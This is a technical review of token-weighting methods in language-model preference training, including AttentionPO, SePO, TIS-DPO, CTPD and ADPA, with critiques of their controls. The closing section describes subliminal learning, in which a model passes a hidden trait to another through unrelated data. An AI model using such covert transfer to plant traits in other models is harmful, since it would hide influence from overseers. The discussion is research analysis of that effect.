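Let $s$ be the benefit of training on the Instruct model's attention and $b$ the benefit of a model training on its own, and assume each is the same for both models. Training the Instruct model on its own attention instead of the SFT model's adds both benefits and raises its length-controlled win rate by 12.2 points, so $s+b=12.2$. Training the SFT model on the Instruct model's attention instead of its own adds $s$ but loses $b$, for a gain of 5.4 points, so $s-b=5.4$. Solving gives $s=8.8$ and $b=3.4$.

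The same calculation on Arena-Hard gives $s=7.4$ and $b=-1.1$, so the model's own attention has no advantage there. On MT-Bench both are small ($s=0.06$, $b=0.14$). On three of the four scores, which model the attention came from mattered more than whether it was the model's own. This is the experiment's best evidence for Huang and colleagues' first conclusion.

The calculation is based on only four training runs and uses all four numbers to estimate its terms. That leaves no data to test the assumption that the effects are equal in both models, and there are good reasons to doubt that assumption.

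The two directions used different data. Both supervising models read answers written by various other models when the SFT model was being trained, but they read the Instruct model's own answers when that model was being trained. A model judging its own text sees phrases that it already assigns high probability to, so some of the 12-point gap could come from this familiarity rather than from a difference in judging ability. The experiment on the SFT model avoids this problem because neither supervisor had written the answers, and its gap was 5 points.

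Huang and colleagues also trained each version only once, and they left the two exchange models out of their repeat evaluations. Even repeating an evaluation can change a score noticeably, as with the SimPO version of the SFT model, which scored 32.3% in the main results but averaged 29.8% in the repeat evaluations.

### The 20-point gain on Arena-Hard

The largest gain over DPO was the SFT model's on Arena-Hard. Trained with the Instruct model's attention, it scored 58.2%, nearly 20 points more than with DPO. This was also higher than the Instruct model's scores with DPO and with its own attention, and far higher than the 37.6% that the Instruct model supplying the weights scored before preference training. On AlpacaEval, the same SFT model had a length-controlled win rate of 27.0%, well below all three Instruct results.

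A score so far out of line deserves suspicion, and the obvious possible cause is answer length. Huang and colleagues give no answer lengths for the exchange models, but the gap between the two AlpacaEval win rates provides indirect evidence. With DPO, the SFT model's raw win rate was 5.2 points below its length-controlled one. With its own attention it was 1.3 points below, and with the Instruct model's attention it was 0.8 points above. This pattern is what we would expect if the answers were getting longer. Length can't explain all of the improvement, because the length-controlled win rate rose too, but it may explain much of the gain on a benchmark with no length penalty.

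The SFT model's answers were also oddly long in this evaluation. On Arena-Hard, the untrained SFT model averaged 437 tokens per answer when Meng and colleagues tested it and 1,254 when Huang and colleagues did. For the DPO version, the averages were 563 and 921. The Instruct models' averages were similar in the two papers, at 596 and 580 tokens for the untrained model and 528 and 533 for the DPO version. Something in the later set-up therefore seems to have lengthened the SFT models' answers in particular. Neither paper explains the difference, but the models may not always have stopped where they should have.

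The Arena-Hard scores also differ between evaluations. Meng and colleagues put the DPO-trained SFT model at 15.9%, clearly below the untrained Instruct model at 22.3%. In Huang and colleagues' evaluation, the DPO-trained SFT model is slightly ahead, at 38.5% to 37.6%. Until someone reruns the test with a different judge and reports the lengths, the 4-point gain in length-controlled win rate is a better guide to how much the Instruct model's attention helped the SFT model. SimPO, which weights all tokens equally, did better on that measure with the same model, at 32.3%.

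### What "stronger" means here

The Instruct and SFT models are both based on Llama-3-8B and have the same size and architecture. The Instruct model is stronger only because Meta tuned it more extensively. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a small model supervised a large one, or if the two models came from different families, with different tokenisers and attention patterns.

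A benchmark score for writing answers is also an indirect measure of a supervising model, which here only has to compare two answers. Huang and colleagues don't report how well either model judges, though they could have checked with almost no extra work by comparing the discarded verdicts with the dataset's labels. Guessing would match the label in 50% of pairs. If the SFT model had matched it in, say, 52% and the Instruct model in 70%, the case for attention as a by-product of good judgement would be much stronger. If both had scored about the same, another explanation would be needed.

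With only two supervising models, any difference between them could be the cause. The Instruct model has had more practice at following instructions such as "reply with A or B", for instance, and may handle the judging prompt better for that reason alone. Three or four checkpoints from a single training process, each a little better than the last, would make a more informative series. (Evidence from other methods on whether better supervisors produce better trained models comes later.)

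### Better weights, or just flatter ones?

A more mundane explanation is that the Instruct model's attention is more evenly spread. Extreme weights concentrate training on a few tokens, which does more harm than flatter weights if those tokens are badly chosen. The Instruct model's weights might then work better without containing any more information about quality.

The statistics seem to support this, but Huang and colleagues measured each model on its own dataset. Within a preferred answer, the attention shares have an average standard deviation of 0.013 for the Instruct model and 0.018 for the SFT model. The Instruct model's dataset has longer answers, which makes the shares and the differences between them smaller.

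The loss multiplies each share by the length of the answer, so the spread of the resulting token weights is the relevant quantity. A rough estimate is the average standard deviation times the average length:

| Supervising model | Answer | Std. deviation of shares | Average length (tokens) | Estimated std. deviation of token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | preferred | 0.0177 | 269 | 4.8 |
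| SFT | rejected | 0.0175 | 235 | 4.1 |
| Instruct | preferred | 0.0126 | 357 | 4.5 |
| Instruct | rejected | 0.0137 | 366 | 5.0 |

By this estimate, the two models' weights are about equally uneven. The figures could be some way off, because each is a product of two averages rather than an average of products. They also come from different answers, whereas both models read the same answers in the exchange, and Huang and colleagues give no statistics for that case. Still, the apparent difference in flatness is no longer good evidence of a real difference.

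The results with uniform weights also count against this explanation. If flatter weights were always better, DPO, which uses uniform weights, would beat both kinds of attention. But on length-controlled win rate, the Instruct model scored 49.0% with uniform weights and 60.8% with its own attention, and the SFT model scored 22.9% with uniform weights and 27.0% with the Instruct model's attention. The explanation could still hold if DPO with AttentionPO's settings would have gained about 12 points on the Instruct model. That is possible, given how much the settings matter, but such a large gain would be surprising because Meng and colleagues had already tuned the DPO baseline.

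One result does fit this explanation. On Arena-Hard, the Instruct model scored 54.0% with uniform weights, 52.1% with its own attention and 45.7% with the SFT model's, the order we would expect if the SFT model's weights were the most uneven. A milder version of the explanation is also still possible, in which some unevenness helps but too much hurts, and the Instruct model's attention might be closer to the right amount.

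### The missing controls

Two small experiments would distinguish these possibilities. One would shuffle the Instruct model's weights, a test also missing from AttentionPO's main results. The shuffled weights would be equally uneven, so if the SFT model did just as well with them, the Instruct model's placement of the larger weights could not explain the result.

The other is to flatten the SFT model's weights until they are as even as the Instruct model's on the same answers. A simple way is to replace each token weight $\omega^t$ with

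$$1+\lambda(\omega^t-1),$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The average stays at 1 and the standard deviation shrinks by the factor $\lambda$, so $\lambda=0.7$ removes 30% of the spread and $\lambda=0$ gives uniform weighting. If the flattened weights worked as well as the Instruct model's, flatness would be a sufficient explanation.

Dutulescu and colleagues ran controls of this kind for their own method. The method leaves the preferred answer alone and gives each token of the rejected answer a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is low where lowering the token's probability would also work against the preferred answer. They set $\beta$ to 0.002, the value at which ordinary DPO had collapsed, and trained two control versions. In one, every rejected token had the same weight, 0.489, the average of the method's own weights. In the other, each weight was a random number between 0 and 1.

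Over three runs each, the method averaged 47.8 across the 11 benchmarks, compared with 45.7 for the constant weight and 44.5 for the random weights. The constant weight reduces the push on rejected answers without choosing between tokens, so most of the recovery from collapse came from pushing less hard overall. Choosing the right tokens added about 2 points.

The random weights did worse than the constant weight, by 1.3 points on average and by 8.5 on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. Uneven weights that carry no information can therefore hurt performance. AttentionPO's weights average 1 and apply to both answers, so the effect may differ in size there. But it may explain the Instruct model's 8-point loss on Arena-Hard, if the SFT model's attention contained too little useful information to offset the harm from weighting tokens unevenly.

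## Can another model's token probabilities do the same job?

Several methods derive token weights from token probabilities instead of attention, usually by measuring how much more likely each token is under one version of a supervising model than under another. These weights can improve preference training, but they can also harm it. In one experiment, token choices from a very small model removed almost all of the gain that ordinary DPO had achieved with the same labels.

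### Reweighting a label or supplying a target

A supervising model's probabilities can enter the loss in two ways. In a reweighting method such as AttentionPO, the preference label still sets the direction of training, and the supervising model only sets how strongly each token counts. In a method that uses the probabilities as a target, they determine which next tokens become more or less likely.

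Reweighting and training towards a target would give different results if someone swapped the labels in the trained model's data but left the supervising model unchanged. With reweighting, the trained model would learn to write the worse answers, while training towards a target would be unaffected because this stage doesn't use the labels. A target can therefore pass on preferences that the labels never contained, whereas reweighting can only change how much the model learns from each part of the labelled answers.

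### SePO keeps 30% of the tokens

Selective Preference Optimization (SePO) is a reweighting method that either counts a token fully or ignores it. Yang and colleagues released it in 2024 and published it at the EMNLP conference in 2025.

They start with a small model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and train a copy of it with DPO on UltraFeedback. They call this copy the oracle. Every token in the dataset then gets a score,

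$$s^t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{oracle}}(y^t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the small model before DPO. A positive score means that DPO made the token more likely. In each preferred answer, SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores. In each rejected answer, it keeps the 30% with the lowest. The larger model then trains on these tokens alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{n_w}\sum_{t\in K_w}\log\pi(y_w^{\,t}) - \frac{\gamma}{n_l}\sum_{t\in K_l}\log\pi(y_l^{\,t})\right).$$

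$K_w$ and $K_l$ are the sets of kept tokens, $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their sizes, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. This loss gives each kept token about 3.3 times the weight it would have in an average over the whole answer, and gives every other token a weight of 0.

Unlike attention, these scores can be positive or negative, so SePO can leave out a factual error in a preferred answer if the oracle learned to make such errors less likely. The scores also depend on the labels, because the oracle learned from those labels.

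Yang and colleagues try to prove that DPO gives an optimal estimate of each token's reward, but their proof doesn't establish this. In their derivation, a token's reward is $\beta$ times its log-probability ratio, plus the change in expected future reward from before the token to after it. When the rewards are summed over a whole answer, these changes cancel, except for a starting value shared by the two answers being compared. But the proof also drops the changes from individual tokens, where they don't cancel. The preference labels are still consistent with other ways of dividing the reward among tokens, so experiments would have to test whether this one identifies useful tokens.

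### How well SePO worked

The main experiment used Pythia-1B as the oracle for the two Pythia models and TinyLLaMA-1.1B for the three others. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Trained model | Untrained | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.8 | 5.72 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5.0 | 12.78 | 11.8 | 14.27 |
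| TinyLLaMA-Chat-1.1B | 1.26 | 1.95 | 1.3 | 3.55 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.58 | 14.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 8.4 | 13.72 | 16.4 | 17.53 |

("Untrained" means before preference training.) SePO scored highest in every row, but on the mathematics and coding questions in MT-Bench it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that these answers depend on a connected chain of steps, and that selecting scattered tokens breaks up the chain.

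The comparison with DPO overstates how much token selection contributes, because SePO also drops the reference model and averages over length. SimPO makes both changes too, and SePO beats it by only about 1 point on the two larger LLaMA models. Yang and colleagues tested the 30% cut-off by varying the share of tokens they kept. Raising the share from 10% to 50% increased LLaMA2-Chat-7B's win rate from 8.4% to 14.8%, but keeping more tokens than that left it at about 14.7%. They conclude that half the tokens are enough to match training on all of them. This is a useful saving, but for this model, leaving out the low-scoring tokens hardly improved the answers.

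Another experiment trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on HH-RLHF, an older dataset with poorer answers. DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate from 8.4% to 7.4%, while SePO raised it to 8.8%. A gain of 0.4 points could easily be noise. SePO did avoid the drop seen with DPO, but training on 30% of the tokens might limit the damage from bad data regardless of how the tokens were chosen.

### What happened with smaller oracles?

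Yang and colleagues also trained Pythia oracles with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters on the same data, and used them to select tokens for the two larger Pythia models. This is a better test of the supervising model than the exchange between the two Llama models, because it uses five supervisors from one family instead of two that differ in unknown ways. The labels and loss stay the same, so only the choice of tokens changes.

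For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rates at four of these sizes were as follows.

| Oracle | Win rate (%) | Difference from DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | about 5.7 | −7.1 |
| 410M | about 13.0 | +0.2 |
| 1B | 14.27 | +1.5 |
| 1.4B | about 14.8 | +2.1 |

The paper reports that the 1.4B result is 1.84 points higher than the 410M oracle's and 9.15 points higher than the 70M oracle's. The first and last rows are calculated from those differences.

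The main result comes from the 410M oracle, which supervised a model with 16.8 times as many parameters. Yang and colleagues say it outperformed DPO, but its lead of 0.2 points is no evidence of that, because Meng and colleagues found standard deviations of more than a point for similar win rates. It is fairer to conclude that a model this small could pick 30% of the tokens without lowering the win rate. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the same oracle reached 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for DPO.

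The 6.9B model started at 5.0%, and DPO raised this to 12.8%. When the 70M oracle chose the tokens, the figure rose only to 5.7%, about a tenth of that gain. The labels were as good as before and still set the direction of every update, so poor token selection alone removed most of the benefit of correct labels.

The score distributions suggest why. The larger oracles gave more tokens very high or very low scores, while the small ones gave most tokens similar scores, in a roughly bell-shaped curve. When scores barely differ, small errors determine which tokens make the top 30%. Weighting tokens by score instead of selecting them would probably reduce the problem, because a token scored too low would still contribute something, whereas SePO discards it.

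Yang and colleagues didn't train on a random 30% of tokens, so it isn't clear whether the 70M oracle's choices were uninformative or actively bad. The series also varies size rather than judging ability, and most of the improvement came between 70M and 410M. Above that, more than tripling the oracle's size added less than 2 points. (Whether SePO should count as weak-to-strong generalisation is a separate question, which comes later.)

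### Oracles trained on less data

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the oracle's size fixed and reduced its training data. They trained TinyLLaMA oracles on random portions of UltraFeedback, drew three samples for each portion, and averaged the results. An oracle trained on 70% of the pairs still brought LLaMA2-Chat-7B to 13.7%, level with SimPO.

Oracles trained on too little data left the trained model with a lower win rate than it had before any preference training. For TinyLLaMA-Chat, with 1.1 billion parameters, this happened when the oracle had seen less than 40% of the pairs. The threshold was 50% for the 7B LLaMA2 model and 70% for the 13B one, so larger models needed better oracles. The 13B model's higher threshold can't be fully explained by it having less to gain, because both LLaMA2 models gained about 9 points with the full oracle.

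It is still surprising that an oracle trained on, say, 60% of UltraFeedback, or roughly 37,000 pairs, could be worse than no oracle. One possible cause is that its scores on those pairs partly reflect the labels it was trained on, while it has to generalise to the many remaining pairs. If this matters, the experiment measures both the oracle's quality and how much of the dataset it was trained on. Separating the two effects would require scoring only pairs the oracle was not trained on.

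The paper's theory doesn't settle this either. The paper argues that an oracle trained on a random subset will, on average, underestimate the reward. But SePO uses only the ranking of tokens within an answer, and underestimating every token by the same amount would not change that ranking.

### TIS-DPO compares a good model with a bad one

SePO compares a DPO-trained model with its starting point. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, instead compare a model biased towards good answers, $\pi^+$, with one biased towards bad answers, $\pi^-$. In the best-performing version, $\pi^+$ comes from ordinary DPO and $\pi^-$ from DPO with the labels swapped. The token weight is

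$$w^t = \exp\!\left(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y^t)}{\pi^-(y^t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right),$$

where "clamp" cuts off values outside the range from −0.5 to 1.5. The constant $\mu$ is 1 for preferred answers and −1 for rejected ones. A token with a log ratio of 1 therefore has a weight of 2.7 in a preferred answer and 0.37 in a rejected one, so training reinforces it strongly in the first case and barely suppresses it in the second. All the weights are positive, which makes TIS-DPO a pure reweighting method.

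Some evidence suggests that the reversed model is worth the extra training. *AlignDistil* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on 1,000 test pairs. The reward from a DPO model and its starting copy agreed with the label on 69.5% of them, while the reward from a DPO model and a reversed one agreed on 71.3%.

The main result for TIS-DPO concerns safety. The safety classifier Llama-Guard rated 74.4% of LLaMA2-7B's answers to harmful requests as safe after ordinary DPO and 96.7% after TIS-DPO, with almost no change in the helpfulness score. When Liu and colleagues set every weight in their loss to 1, they got 74.9%, so nearly all of the improvement can be attributed to the weights. AttentionPO lacks a matched control of this kind. Safety data may be a favourable case for token weighting, though, since a refusal often depends on a few words.

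Their other control, which used random weights, is less convincing as evidence that badly placed weights do severe harm. Only 21% of answers were safe, but Liu and colleagues describe the weights as random numbers between the clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew them evenly from that range, a quarter were negative, and training pushed those tokens in the wrong direction. In that case, the control tested partly reversed labels as well as bad emphasis.

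The source of the contrast made a large difference. Fine-tuning one copy on the preferred answers and another on the rejected ones gave 89.6%, while using a single model under two instructions, one to be harmless and one to be harmful, gave 75.9%. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to a mismatch between the dataset's answers and the text the model would write. When they had the model generate its own pairs, the two-instruction version reached 68.3% and DPO 49.8%. That fits the suspicion that the Instruct model's attention worked well partly because the answers were its own. However, contrasting instructions had also produced those pairs, so the weighting method's task was unusually easy.

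In all of these versions, both supervising models are variants of the model being trained. So TIS-DPO shows that probabilities can supply good token weights, but not that a different model's probabilities can.

### CTPD uses a larger model with a different tokeniser

*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights from a different, larger model. SePO requires the two models to share a tokeniser, because otherwise a score for one model's token may have no counterpart in the other. CTPD solves this by matching the text by characters. If one tokeniser splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" and the other into "unh" and "appy", the tokens don't match, but both pairs cover the same seven characters, so CTPD treats them as one aligned span. A span's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so CTPD can use the TIS-DPO formula to give the span a single weight.

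CTPD also uses the supervising model as the reference model. In the gradient of the DPO loss, the reference model affects only how strongly each pair counts, so pairs count more when the supervising model separates the two answers more clearly than the trained model does. CTPD therefore reweights between pairs as well as within answers, while the label still determines the direction of the update.

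Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.4 across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics when supervised by Qwen-2.5-14B, compared with 66.2 for TIS-DPO and 65.6 for DPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger model's guidance and support this with tests that replace one part at a time. Combined with their TIS-DPO result, those tests form a two-by-two comparison.

| | Reference: trained model's starting copy | Reference: supervising model |
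|---|---|---|
| Weights from the trained model's own variants | 66.16 | 65.88 |
| Weights from the supervising model's variants | 65.27 | 67.42 |

Taking only the weights from the larger model lowered the average by 0.9 points, and using the larger model only as the reference lowered it by 0.3. The average improved only when both came from the larger model, and the paper doesn't discuss why. The differences are small, each figure comes from a single training run, and the TIS-DPO result in the top left was obtained by weighting single tokens rather than spans. But the left-hand column is the closest match to the exchange of attention between the Llama models, since only the source of the weights changes, and in that column the larger model's weights didn't help.

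CTPD's random-weight control has the same problem as TIS-DPO, but worse. Nguyen and colleagues drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, so about half of them were negative. Because of this, the resulting average of 54.8, well below the untrained model's 63.0, is weak evidence that choosing the right tokens matters.

### Distilled RL redistributes a reward

Token probabilities can reweight a reward much as a label can. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the trained model writes several answers to a problem, and each answer receives a single score. Answers that score above the group's average have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

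Distilled RL multiplies a token's advantage by a weight based on

$$\rho^t = \frac{\pi_{\text{supervising}}(y^t)}{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y^t)}.$$

The method limits extreme ratios and rescales the rest so that their geometric mean within the answer is 1. A token then gets more of the credit if the supervising model assigns it a relatively high probability. The reward still determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely, so the method reweights the reward and supplies no target.

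When Qwen3-8B supervised Qwen3-4B, reweighting averaged 59.0 over ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.0 for on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the trained model writes the answers, and its target is to match the supervising model's probabilities at every token. Reweighting therefore made better use of the same supervising model in this test than distillation did. The advantage was larger for a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose way of reasoning differed more from its supervisor's, at 40.0 to 35.3.

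Distilled RL applies these weights only to answers with a positive advantage, and sets every weight in the others to 1. Without this exception, the Qwen3-4B average fell by 8.8 points. In a failed answer, a high ratio would increase the penalty on tokens to which the supervising model gives high probability. TIS-DPO avoids this by reversing the sign of $\mu$ for rejected answers, and SePO does so by selecting the lowest-scoring tokens. AttentionPO has no such safeguard and uses attention weights for both answers, so training lowers the probability of a sound passage more when it attracts attention in a rejected answer.

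Reweighting can still transfer information that isn't in the reward. Wang and colleagues used the trained model as its own supervisor, changing only the supervisor's temperature, which controls how random its choices are. They lowered this temperature when the trained model's entropy (a measure of randomness) was above 0.5 and raised it otherwise. Distilled RL moved the trained model's entropy towards 0.5, although the reward had nothing to do with entropy. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not have this effect.

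### ADPA supplies a target

*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same score as SePO for a different purpose. Its method, ADPA, trains a large supervising model with DPO and compares it with the copy from before that training. ADPA scores every candidate for the next token, whereas SePO scores only the token that appears in the dataset. In practice, ADPA stores scores for about 50 of the most likely candidates. The smaller model writes its own answers, and training shifts its probabilities at each position towards candidates with high scores.

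Suppose DPO raised the supervising model's probability for one candidate from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowered another's from 0.2 to 0.1. Their scores are +0.69 and −0.69, so the trained model learns to use the first more and the second less. This step uses no label for whether the answer as a whole is good. Labels affect it only through the supervising model's earlier training, so ADPA is a method that supplies a target. A second term in the loss trains the model to imitate the dataset's answers, in order to preserve its basic abilities.

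With Llama-3.1-8B supervising Llama-3.2-1B, ADPA scored 3.88 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 3.40. ADPA's reported 50% win rate on AlpacaEval is true by construction, because Gao and colleagues used the ADPA model's own answers as the baseline. DPO's win rate against those answers was 33%. Removing the comparison between the two versions of the supervising model weakened the results. A 500-million-parameter model that learned from the DPO-trained version's probabilities alone had a 31.6% win rate against the full method.

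Zhang and colleagues proved how closely token rewards and targets are related. Take the reward given by a DPO model and its starting copy, and train another model to maximise it, with the usual penalty for straying from that copy. This is mathematically equivalent to matching a target distribution at every token. The target's logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, are

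$$z^* = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\,z_{\text{DPO}} + \left(1-\frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\right)z_{\text{ref}},$$

where $\beta_0$ is the penalty strength from the DPO training and $\beta$ is the new one. If they are equal, the target is the DPO model itself. If $\beta$ is half of $\beta_0$, the target lies twice as far from the starting copy, in the same direction. The log-probability ratio that SePO uses to filter labelled tokens can therefore also define a complete target, and only the loss determines which of the two jobs it does.

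## Why would one model's attention help another, and when would it fail?

Attention, like token probabilities, can be used as a training target or to weight tokens. AttentionPO uses it only to weight tokens, so it is hard to tell what in the Instruct model's attention helped the SFT model. Two experiments from 2026 give more direct evidence, because their models learned to copy a supervising model's attention.

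### Copying a larger model's attention

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images and videos. The trained model was Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and the supervising model was its larger relative Qwen-2.5-VL-32B. The trained model writes an answer, and both models then process it. For each token $t$ of the answer, the method takes the last layer's attention to everything before that token and averages it over the heads, as AttentionPO does. This gives a distribution $p^t$ for the trained model and $q^t$ for the supervising model, and the loss is the distance between them, summed over the answer:

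$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_t \text{JSD}(p^t, q^t), \qquad \text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

This Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two models attend identically, and it has a fixed maximum, which keeps training stable. The full objective combines it with a reward for correct answers and ordinary distillation on token probabilities. The table compares results with and without the attention term on seven of the 15 benchmarks.

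| Benchmark | Untrained | Ordinary distillation | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in images) | 70.7 | 68.1 | 72.3 |
| MuirBench (several images) | 44.9 | 39.9 | 43.4 |
| CVBench (basic vision) | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| NExTQA (cause and time in videos) | 73.7 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Video-MME (general video) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| LongVideoBench (long videos) | 57.0 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
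| MVBench (actions over time) | 63.4 | 65.5 | 65.5 |

Copying attention raised 12 of the 15 scores, left two unchanged and lowered one. Some of the largest gains partly made up for losses from ordinary distillation. Distillation had pushed the model below its starting score on V* and NExTQA, so the net gain over the untrained model was only 1.6 points on each. On MuirBench, the model still scored lower than it had before training.

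The image scores may also contain an error. Four of the eight, including V*, are identical to those of a different model in the same table. The paper's text gives gains of 3.6 points on V* and 1.8 on MuirBench, but the gains calculated from the table are 4.2 and 3.5. The video gains in the text match the table, so NExTQA is the safer example.

It isn't clear that the improvement came from the supervising model's greater ability. In another version, the 7B model had no supervisor and learned to repeat the attention patterns behind its own high-scoring answers and avoid those behind its low-scoring ones. This version scored 73.3 on V* and 74.1 on NExTQA, about the same as copying the 32B model's attention. Li and colleagues did not try copying the attention of a smaller or equally capable model, which would have been a more useful comparison.

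### Copying from a model that has seen the solution

In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in size by using one model in both roles. In their method, On-Policy Attention Self-Distillation, the trained model attempts a mathematics problem. The supervising model, a frozen copy of the trained model from the start of training, reads the same attempt along with the correct solution.

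The supervising model can attend to the solution, which isn't in the trained model's input. The method therefore drops the attention on the solution and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. If the supervising model gives 60% of its attention to the solution, 30% to one earlier line and 10% to another, the targets for those two lines are 75% and 25%. These targets still depend on the solution, because it was in the supervising model's input when the attention was computed.

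The next table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sets of competition problems.

| Trained model | Untrained | Copying probabilities | Copying probabilities and attention | Gain from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.75 | 29.04 | 34.02 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.80 | 42.36 | 50.76 | 8.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.57 | 49.45 | 55.42 | 5.97 |

Part of the largest gain again comes from avoiding harm, since copying probabilities alone made the 4B model worse. During that training, its answers grew from about 1,100 to 6,100 tokens, while with the attention term they stayed below 1,600. When Arib and colleagues raised the test's limit on answer length from 16,000 to 38,000 tokens, the gap shrank from 8.4 to 5.8 points, so some of it probably came from answers that were cut off at the limit.

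The rest may simply come from reduced drift, since the supervising model is the starting model and copying its attention could keep the trained model close to it. The ablations on the 1.7B model count against this. Copying attention alone, without the probabilities, scored 30.97, which is 2.2 points above the untrained model, and staying close to that model can't produce an improvement over it. The two methods also limit extreme losses differently, but another control rules this out as the explanation, because copying probabilities alone still scored 29.09 with matching limits.

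It is less certain that the solution was responsible. The supervising model also ran in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which the trained model did not use, and no ablation tested a supervising model without the solution. The shuffling ablations moved only the attention that had fallen on the solution. Moving it to parts of the problem text scored 31.39, and moving it to randomly chosen parts scored 32.15. The main method, which drops this attention, scored higher than both.

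Copying only the last layer's attention also beat copying the last two or three, which fits AttentionPO's preference for the last layer.

Copying attention is older than today's language models. Arib and colleagues trace it to a 2016 method by Zagoruyko and Komodakis for image-recognition networks, and by 2020 researchers were using it to compress transformers.

Both 2026 experiments use a loss that makes the trained model attend to the same places as the supervising model while it writes, and neither is preference training. AttentionPO instead takes attention from a model that is judging finished answers, and does not train the other model to imitate it. The 2026 experiments show that last-layer attention, even averaged over all heads, can contain information that a second model can use and did not get from token probabilities, but they don't show that attention identifies which tokens deserve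 credit.

### Does attention show what a model relies on?

Researchers have argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if it does, attention should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and changing it a lot should change the prediction. Often neither was true. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces one of their examples, in which a model reads that John travelled to the garden and has to say where John is. Moving the attention to an irrelevant word left the model's output almost unchanged.

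*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes how Serrano and Smith tested attention by removing it. Setting the largest attention weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged. Tokens with the largest weights mattered more than those with the smallest, but removing tokens in order of attention was an inefficient way to change a decision, and often required removing a large number of them.

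Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in "Attention is not not Explanation". According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the substitute attention weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. When they fixed attention to be uniform, the model did about as well as before on some datasets. A model that doesn't need attention for a task is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They argued that attention can offer one plausible explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

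Most of this evidence comes from small text classifiers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that these were mainly recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many heads in every layer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

### Does AttentionPO need attention to be an explanation?

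The method only requires that tokens with more attention are, on average, more worth training on. This could be true even if the attention had no influence on the judge's verdict. Attention could also explain the verdict perfectly and still make bad token weights, for example if the judge picked an answer because it was flattering.

However, the usual interpretation of the exchange, that a better judge has better attention, holds only if attention and judgement are linked. If they aren't, the Instruct model's advantage could come from any other difference between the two models.

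Serrano and Smith's approach would be easy to adapt. One could delete the 10% of tokens with the largest attention weights from both answers, ask the model for a new verdict, and compare how often the verdict changes with how often it changes after deleting a random 10%. If the Instruct model's verdicts depended on its high-attention tokens and the SFT model's did not, that would support the usual interpretation.

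Last-layer attention can also highlight the wrong tokens. By the last layer, a token's hidden state has taken in information from the tokens before it, so heavy attention to a full stop may reflect the content of the whole sentence. Training could then give the full stop a large weight even if the judge relied on the right sentence.

### Do related models help each other more?

The SFT and Instruct models were both trained from Llama-3-8B. This may matter because research on subliminal learning has found that one model can more easily influence another in unexpected ways when they share a base model.

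Cloud, Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A supervising model is told to love cats, for example, and then writes sequences of numbers. Another model trains on those numbers and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often, although the data contain no mention of cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly between models with the same base. Their theory is that when two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's outputs on any subject moves it in a similar direction overall.

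Later work has weakened the claim that a shared base is necessary, but not the claim that it helps. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what two small Pythia models had in common. They counted a run as a clear success if the trained model's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control model.

| What the two models shared | Clear successes (% of runs) | Median rise in preference in those runs (points) |
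|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

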